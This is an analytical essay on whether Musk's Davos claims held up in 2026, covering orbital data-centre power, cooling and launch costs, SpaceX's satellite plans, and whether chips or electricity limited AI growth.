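A solar panel in orbit produces 4.5 times as much electricity as one at an excellent desert site with a capacity factor of 30%, and nearly ten times as much as one at an average Chinese plant. Musk's figure of five is therefore fair, but it depends on the orbit. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends about a third of its time in the Earth's shadow, which would cut the gain from 5.4 to about 3.6 and require it to carry batteries.

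### Is it easy to cool a computer in space?

Musk told Fink that space is only three degrees above absolute zero in the shade, so a radiator pointed away from the sun makes "a very efficient cooling system". The temperature is about right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from equipment. A vacuum has nothing to carry it, as *Space-CIM* (2026) points out, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), though sympathetic to Musk's plan, calls it a fallacy to treat space as a perfect place to dump heat.

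The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount of heat a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area in square metres, and T is the surface temperature in kelvin, which counts from absolute zero. σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is how well the surface radiates, up to a maximum of 1. At 300 kelvin (27°C) and an ε of 0.9, each side of a flat radiator radiates about 413 watts per square metre, so both sides together radiate about 830. Chips using a gigawatt would need 1.2 square kilometres of radiator.

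The amount of heat the radiator sheds depends almost entirely on its own temperature. If the surroundings were at 200 kelvin instead of three, it would still shed 80% as much heat. Running the radiator hotter makes a much bigger difference, because doubling its temperature multiplies the heat it sheds by 16. Two days before his Davos session, Musk wrote on X that AI chips are designed to run at 370 kelvin, or 97°C. At that temperature, shedding a gigawatt takes only about half a square kilometre of radiator.

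*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) applies the formula to SpaceX's existing Starlink satellites. To shed 40 kilowatts of heat at 370 kelvin, a satellite needs a two-sided radiator of about 19 square metres, and the paper finds it plausible that a 100-kilowatt satellite could do without pumps. But the calculation leaves out the heat that the radiator absorbs from the Earth and the sun, and it treats the surface as a perfect emitter. The chips would also have to be hotter than 370 kelvin for heat to flow from them to the radiator.

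Satellites can be cooled in orbit, but the radiators add size and weight. At 20% efficiency, the solar panels for a gigawatt would cover about 3.7 square kilometres, three times the area of radiators at 300 kelvin. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes using one surface as both solar panel and radiator, with the chips spread out behind the solar cells, so that the satellite needs no separate radiator and no moving parts for cooling.

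### What it costs to launch a data centre

Weight matters because SpaceX or its customers have to pay to launch every kilogram. *Orbital Data Centers*, an engineering study from April 2026, finds that orbital data centres are technically feasible but would weigh tens of kilograms for each kilowatt delivered. SpaceX is more optimistic. According to Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that a million tonnes of satellites a year would provide 100 gigawatts of computing, which works out at 10 kilograms per kilowatt.

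Launching a kilogram into space cost around $1,000 in the spring, according to Michigan Public (2026), and Google thought the price would have to fall to $200 before data centres in space began to make sense. At Davos, Musk predicted a price "under $100 a pound" once SpaceX could fully reuse its Starship rocket. That is under about $220 per kilogram, which only roughly meets Google's threshold. He also expected full reuse to cut the price a hundredfold, which would bring it from $1,000 to $10 per kilogram.

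The table gives the cost of launching one kilowatt of computing at these prices.

| Launch price per kilogram | At 10 kg per kilowatt | At 30 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (spring 2026) | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $220 (Musk's forecast) | $2,200 | $6,600 |
| $10 (a hundredfold fall) | $100 | $300 |

A kilowatt of electricity on the ground, bought around the clock for five years at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,500. At the 2026 launch price, launching even SpaceX's lightest satellites costs more than that per kilowatt. At $220 it costs less, but only if the satellites really are that light. The comparison favours space because it leaves out the cost of the satellite and the fact that nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. *Orbital Data Centers* reaches a similar conclusion after a much more detailed analysis. It finds that space could compete for general computing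 only if satellites were light, long-lived, heavily used, and very cheap to build and launch.

Electricity costs vary by region, so the study recommends repeating the comparison for each one. Delays on the ground could also change the result, because a company that would otherwise wait three years for a grid connection might pay well over $3,500 per kilowatt to have its chips working sooner. Speed is Musk's best argument for orbit, but his claim at Davos was about cost.

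### SpaceX's plans at the end of 2026

On 25 November the FCC gave SpaceX conditional permission for up to a million data-centre satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the deadlines: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040. The FCC postponed a decision on how SpaceX may dispose of some of them. In March SpaceX (2026) had promised to deploy the satellites in phases to measure how frequent launches and satellites burning up affect the atmosphere.

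*One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that each satellite would carry an average of 175 kilowatts of computing, for a total of 175 gigawatts. That is about three times the average power use of all the world's data centres in 2025. In July the plan had been for 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). The FCC gave permission without judging whether the plan would be profitable, which Heffernan notes it considers outside its job.

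To keep a million satellites in orbit, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day, if each lasted five years. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a 175-kilowatt satellite would weigh 1.75 tonnes, so the replacements would require nearly ten Starship launches a day, each carrying 100 tonnes. At Davos, Musk spoke of eventually adding "hundreds of terawatts a year" in space. At the same weight per kilowatt and the same payload, even one hundred terawatts a year would take 10 million launches, or about 27,000 a day.

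SpaceX's schedule is much faster than the FCC's. Its share prospectus promised deployment "as early as 2028", and executives told investors in June that they were aiming for a first demonstration by late 2027, according to *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026). Musk later wrote that a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin computer adapted for space would launch in the last quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028", as OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says* reported.

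Even if SpaceX keeps to that schedule, the first launch would come at most about three months before January 2028, the earlier of Musk's two Davos dates for space being the cheapest place to run AI. The later date, January 2029, would give SpaceX little more than a year after that launch to go from one test computer to satellites that run AI more cheaply than any data centre on Earth. To do that, it would need Starship launches at a fraction of the 2026 price.

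## Did chips outrun the power supply in 2026?

When Musk predicted "more chips than we can turn on", he was predicting that electricity would become AI's binding constraint, the input whose shortage holds growth back. Electricity is the binding constraint if finished chips stand idle for want of it, and if more electricity, with nothing else changed, would put them to work. For a company that owns C chips needing w kilowatts each, and has P kilowatts at its sites:

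Working chips = the smaller of C and P ÷ w

Suppose the company has a million chips that each need 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. With 1.2 gigawatts, it can run 800,000 of them. Another 300 megawatts would let it run the rest, while any extra chips would sit unused. With 1.8 gigawatts, it can run all the chips with 300 megawatts to spare, and it would need more chips to increase its computing capacity.

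Nobody publishes a count of the world's idle chips, so the evidence has to come from other signs.

| Sign | If power is short | If chips are short |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | They pile up | Buyers install all they can get |
| New data centres | They stand empty, waiting for electricity | They have electricity and wait for chips |
| Longest waits | Grid connections, transformers, turbines | Chips, memory, chip packaging |
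| Old chips | Owners swap them for chips that do more per watt | Owners keep them running |

The rent for a working chip is less useful, because it covers both the chip and its electricity and rises when either is scarce.

### Where electricity ran short

Many American data centres had to wait for power in 2026. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the New York University research institute DRI, reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity planned for the year faced delays or cancellation, and attributes this to a shortage of power equipment. Buyers waited two to two and a half years for a transformer before the AI boom, and four or five years by 2026. The power company AEP Ohio had stopped connecting new data centres because its grid couldn't take the load.

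Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the problem is getting it to the data centres. This supports Musk's complaint but not his explanation, which was that total supply grows too slowly.

According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that planned data centre projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and it doesn't expect developers to build them all. The two data centres in Santa Clara might stand empty for years for the same reason, but companies may be able to install the chips meant for them somewhere else.

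The list of planned projects behind the NYU figures probably misses a lot of capacity, such as converted factories, sites that opened the year before, and space freed when companies retired old servers. A project can also count as delayed when it is only a few months late. The figures leave only about six gigawatts of new American capacity on schedule, while the chips added in the United States during 2026 needed roughly 18 gigawatts by the estimate in the previous section. If the figures covered everything, Musk would have been right by a wide margin, but two thirds of the new chips would have had nowhere to run, and their owners would surely have stopped ordering more.

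### Power plants next to the data centre

Companies that couldn't wait for the grid built their own power plants. In February, Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a power company takes a year just to study a large connection, so xAI connected a set of gas turbines to power its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. He said xAI had trouble getting permits in Tennessee, so it put the plant a few miles away in Mississippi and ran power lines back across the border.

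Musk estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about one gigawatt, or three kilowatts each. That includes cooling on the hottest day of the year and spare generators for when others are under repair, which he said newcomers forget to count. He also said that turbine makers had sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. So a company that builds its own power plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead.

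Musk's own company got through that queue quickly. SpaceX (2026) told investors in August that its computing capacity had grown from 400 megawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026, a 3.5-fold increase, and that it expected more than two gigawatts by the end of the year. Musk was warning during those twelve months that the industry would run short of power.

Patel put energy at 10 to 15% of the total cost of owning a data centre, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only that much. SpaceX said that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. At that rate of return, paying a very high price for a turbine makes more sense than leaving a data centre's chips switched off.

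Epoch AI came to a similar view before Davos, arguing in a December 2025 newsletter that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". Its *AI energy use* lists that newsletter, along with a finding that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Builders of the biggest sites were clearly finding electricity, but that doesn't mean everyone could. If factories can't make more turbines, each one that SpaceX buys at a high price leaves one fewer for other companies.

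### Shortages of wafers, memory and packaging

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply them with data. Factories cut the dies from silicon discs called wafers, then join them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips.

*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 but that chip production replaced it in 2026. It found shortages at every step of production. TSMC, which appears in the table below, is the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips.

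| Step | Evidence of a shortage | When relief might come |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | TSMC's lines for its 3-nanometre process ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025, and near or above 100% from late that year | 2027, according to TSMC's chief executive |
| Memory | Some prices rose by more than 600% during 2025 | Perhaps not until 2030, according to the head of the memory maker SK Hynix |
| Packaging | Analysts cut their forecast of Google's chip production for 2026 from four million to three million | Already easing, after severe shortages in 2023 |

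Manufacturers couldn't respond quickly because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. They had also been cautious because they had expanded after the pandemic to meet orders that turned out to be partly duplicates. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. TSMC's chief executive said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real.

For a while, AI companies got round this by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but that stopped working as their own share of production grew. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the main type of advanced packaging, so there was little left to take from other buyers.

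How buyers used their old equipment is better evidence than any statement about shortages. Meta decided to keep some older data centres running for longer than planned because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. A company with spare chips and too little power would instead replace its old machines with ones that do more work per watt. CNAS also reports that an H100, a 2022 model, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. Scarce electricity alone could raise the rent, but it would also give owners a reason to retire such an inefficient chip.

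In March, uncertainty over American rules held up Nvidia's sales of its H200 chip to China. Nvidia moved the production capacity it had reserved at TSMC to its newest chips. OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered those chips and evidently expected to have enough power to run them.

CNAS had a reason to stress the shortage, which it uses to argue against selling chips to China. But the price increases and Meta's decision don't depend on CNAS's opinion of China. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025.

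Nvidia's results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The company's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026). Sales figures don't show whether buyers have plugged the chips in, so unused chips could in principle have been piling up. But it seems unlikely that this went on for a whole year while customers kept increasing their orders.

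By autumn, chip production was catching up for at least one supplier. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second and with twice the combined computing power. If each chip draws about one kilowatt and chips use around 40% of a data centre's electricity, those shipments would need two gigawatts, roughly the total capacity SpaceX expected to have by the end of the year. A few more quarters like that could make electricity the tighter limit again.

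### What companies told their investors

The big cloud companies, which rent out computing power, said all year that they could sell more than they had, but they seldom said what they were short of. Google's Sundar Pichai called his company "supply constrained", and Amazon's Andy Jassy said it could grow faster with more supply. Either remark would fit a shortage of chips or of power. Microsoft was more specific in late 2025, naming energy as its main concern. The general picture hadn't changed by October 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) described demand at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon as "hot" and their spending on AI as "monstrous".

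Musk described chips as a constraint before and after Davos. On 6 January he said his choice was to "hit the chip wall or make a fab" (a chip factory). Six days after Davos he told Tesla's investors that the company would have to build a fab to remove a "probable constraint in three or four years", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026). In March he announced the project, called Terafab, in Austin. Fortune (2026) reported that he said existing suppliers couldn't meet all of Tesla's needs, and The American Bazaar quoted him as saying, "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips". In its share offering documents, SpaceX also warned of a likely chip shortage, according to *Musk Warns of Likely SpaceX Chip Shortage, Aims to Make GPUs In-House*.

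CNAS collected many of the industry's statements on this. The table sets some of them beside Musk's.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | What was short |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Musk | Chips |
| 15 January | C. C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC | Wafers, "not the power consumption" |
| 22 January | Musk, at Davos | Electricity |
| 28 January | Susan Li, finance chief of Meta | "Capacity", of an unspecified kind |
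| 28 January | Musk, to Tesla's investors | Chips, in three or four years |
| 5 February | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Chips |
| March | Musk, on the Terafab | Chips |
| 24 March | Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer | Memory, having been power "in the past" |

Altman and Lightcap are the most useful sources because OpenAI buys both chips and power and gains nothing by exaggerating one shortage over the other. Wei's company, TSMC, sells chips and benefits when customers think they are scarce, but he said he was passing on what those customers had told him.

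Musk's statements of 22 and 28 January are consistent, since power could run short in 2026 and chips in 2029 or 2030. His other statements are harder to reconcile with these. On 5 February he said, "We'll take as many chips as our suppliers will give us", and that he had asked TSMC, Samsung and Micron to build factories faster. He would have little reason to want either if he expected to have more chips than he could turn on within the year.

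TechInsights' *SpaceX's Quiet AI Empire Revealed in Galactic S-1* (2026) argued in May that the main bottleneck was the infrastructure for computing and power, rather than chips, as the industry believed. Its example was SpaceX, which had a gigawatt of computing with its own power supply and had leased capacity to Anthropic for $45 billion. But the lease covered both chips and electricity, so it doesn't show which of the two Anthropic lacked. TechInsights also describes a $55 billion chip factory that SpaceX was planning with Intel, which suggests that SpaceX could not buy all the chips it wanted.

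According to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, StatementDog's Chinese summary of SpaceX's August call, the company was aiming for 10 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2027. It was planning 20 gigawatts of power and cooling equipment and expected to reach at least 15. Planning for twice the target looks like insurance against late deliveries, so SpaceX evidently still took power seriously as a risk, but it also thought it could get the equipment.

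The same summary says that demand for AI computing was growing by 200% a year and supply by only 20%. The 20% figure is very unlikely, because the world's AI computing capacity grew by 160% in a year, according to Epoch AI.

### Can data centres get enough electricity by 2030?

In November the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the same picture in its headline. The starting point was about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The yearly growth is:

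(1,000 ÷ 485)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 16%

In steady power, that is a rise from 55 to 114 gigawatts. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, or 44 gigawatts.

Chips are on a far steeper path. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and each chip does 40% more work per watt, as Epoch AI estimates, the chips' demand for power grows by:

2.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.86-fold a year

Epoch AI put the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If it grew 1.86-fold a year for five years, it would reach around 660 gigawatts, nearly six times what the IEA expects all data centres to use. The real gap would be somewhat smaller, because capacity is a maximum and the IEA counts actual use. But even if AI data centres drew 60% of their maximum on average, they would use about 400 gigawatts.

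The two trends can't both continue until 2030. If the IEA is right and the 60% is about right, AI data centres used 18 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and will use 62 in 2030, growth of 28% a year. With chips that improve by 40% a year, computing power could still grow about 1.8-fold annually, though that is much slower than 2.6-fold.

Data centres could get more than the 1,000 terawatt-hours the IEA projects, because its projection allows for shortages of memory and chip packaging as well as slow grid connections and scarce power equipment. If chip factories expanded faster than the IEA expects, companies would have a reason to pay for more power stations. The figures support Musk's general point that chip production can't keep growing at its recent pace for many years if the electricity supply grows slowly, but they don't show that chips outran the power supply in 2026.

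### China has the power and lacks the chips

China is the best place to see what happens when power is plentiful but chips are scarce. It added 355 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2023, compared with 29 gigawatts in the United States, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember cited by the technology writer Azeem Azhar. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which rarely run at full output, but the difference is still very large. China also makes more transformers and other grid equipment than any other country, according to NYU DRI.

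China has ample electricity but is short of advanced AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China, along with some of the machines and parts needed to make them. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates that this was roughly a third of China's AI computing power, which would put the total at about two million H100s. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need three gigawatts, which is less than China's electricity supply grew every three weeks in 2025. Chinese-made chips may need more power for the same work, but China could easily supply even five times as much.

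Electricity does not seem to be the main limit everywhere. If it were, the largest AI data centres ought to be in China, but Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

Some Chinese companies got round the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. On 19 November the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

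Moonshot's expectation is informative because the rule wouldn't change China's electricity supply, and more power stations in Inner Mongolia wouldn't bring the next model forward. But this is a forecast about one company, the rule requires licences for the rentals rather than banning them, and a slower release schedule is only a rough measure of slower progress.

Musk was therefore right at Davos to treat China as an exception to the power shortage. He meant the comparison as a warning to the United States, but the Americans were in the better position in 2026, because rich companies could still buy gas turbines at high prices, while Chinese laboratories couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips.

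### Does either one set the pace of capability?

Shortages of electricity and chips limit how many people can use AI. In March, Anthropic tightened the limits on how much its customers could use Claude at peak hours. Such limits don't show whether shortages also delay more capable models, including one smarter than any human.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms, rather than more computing, have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable in the world at release. Outsiders had typically overestimated the number of operations.

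A training run of that size needs little electricity compared with what data centres already use. An H100 at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 100,000 of them would finish 10^26 operations in 29 days. At 1.1 kilowatts each, they would use about 76 gigawatt-hours. The world's data centres used more than 6,000 times as much in 2025. A company with one large data centre could train such a model during a severe national power shortage, although it might not have enough power to serve a billion users afterwards.

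In December 2025, Epoch AI found a strong but less one-sided effect. It estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, while the compute used to train notable models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. That is equivalent to about 2.6 doublings a year from better software and 2.2 from more compute, so software was slightly ahead.

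The cost of using a model has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that was well above the average rate. Savings like these let the same chips and power do far more work, but CNAS found that demand had grown even faster.

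A shortage of computing could also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need computers to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled this by assuming that investment in compute also speeds up algorithmic progress. In their model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute doubled half as often, time horizons would too. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months, and horizons would grow about threefold a year instead of tenfold.

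Their result depends on the assumption that AI cannot improve its own software without extra hardware, but people who expect a rapid take-off think it will. The result also relies on time horizons and compute both having grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Because they rose together, the data can't show how much one caused the other.

Kaplan's account fits their view better than it first appears, because he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its yearly spending was growing fourfold. If training the finished models cost so little, most of that money must have gone to experiments and to serving customers. Fewer chips would have meant fewer experiments, and probably slower progress on the algorithms that Kaplan credits.

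A shortage of computing could delay the AI smarter than any human that Musk forecast, but more gradually than it delays deployment, because a laboratory can move chips from customers to research when it has to. In 2026, laboratories were short of computing mostly because they didn't have enough chips.

### Judging "maybe even later this year"

By 6 December there was no sign that the world was making more chips than it could power. Buyers were still paying very high prices for memory, keeping old servers in use, and asking for more chips than TSMC could make. Some companies surely had chips they couldn't yet power, as they have had for years, but Musk was describing an industry-wide surplus outside China.

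Musk's date was wrong, unless something very unusual happens in the last three weeks of the year. He had said "maybe", so it is a small miss. The main shortage apparently moved in the opposite direction from the one he described, which is more awkward for him. Power had been the more common constraint in the two years before he spoke, but chips replaced it around the time he told Fink that a chip surplus was coming.

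Musk could still be right that chips will outrun the power supply "very soon". TSMC expects chip supply to catch up with demand in 2027, whereas American data centres wait four or five years for some transformers and, according to Musk, turbine makers have no capacity to sell before 2031. Altman said the bottleneck "goes back and forth", and it could easily return to power. An early sign would be memory prices falling while the queue for turbines got no shorter.
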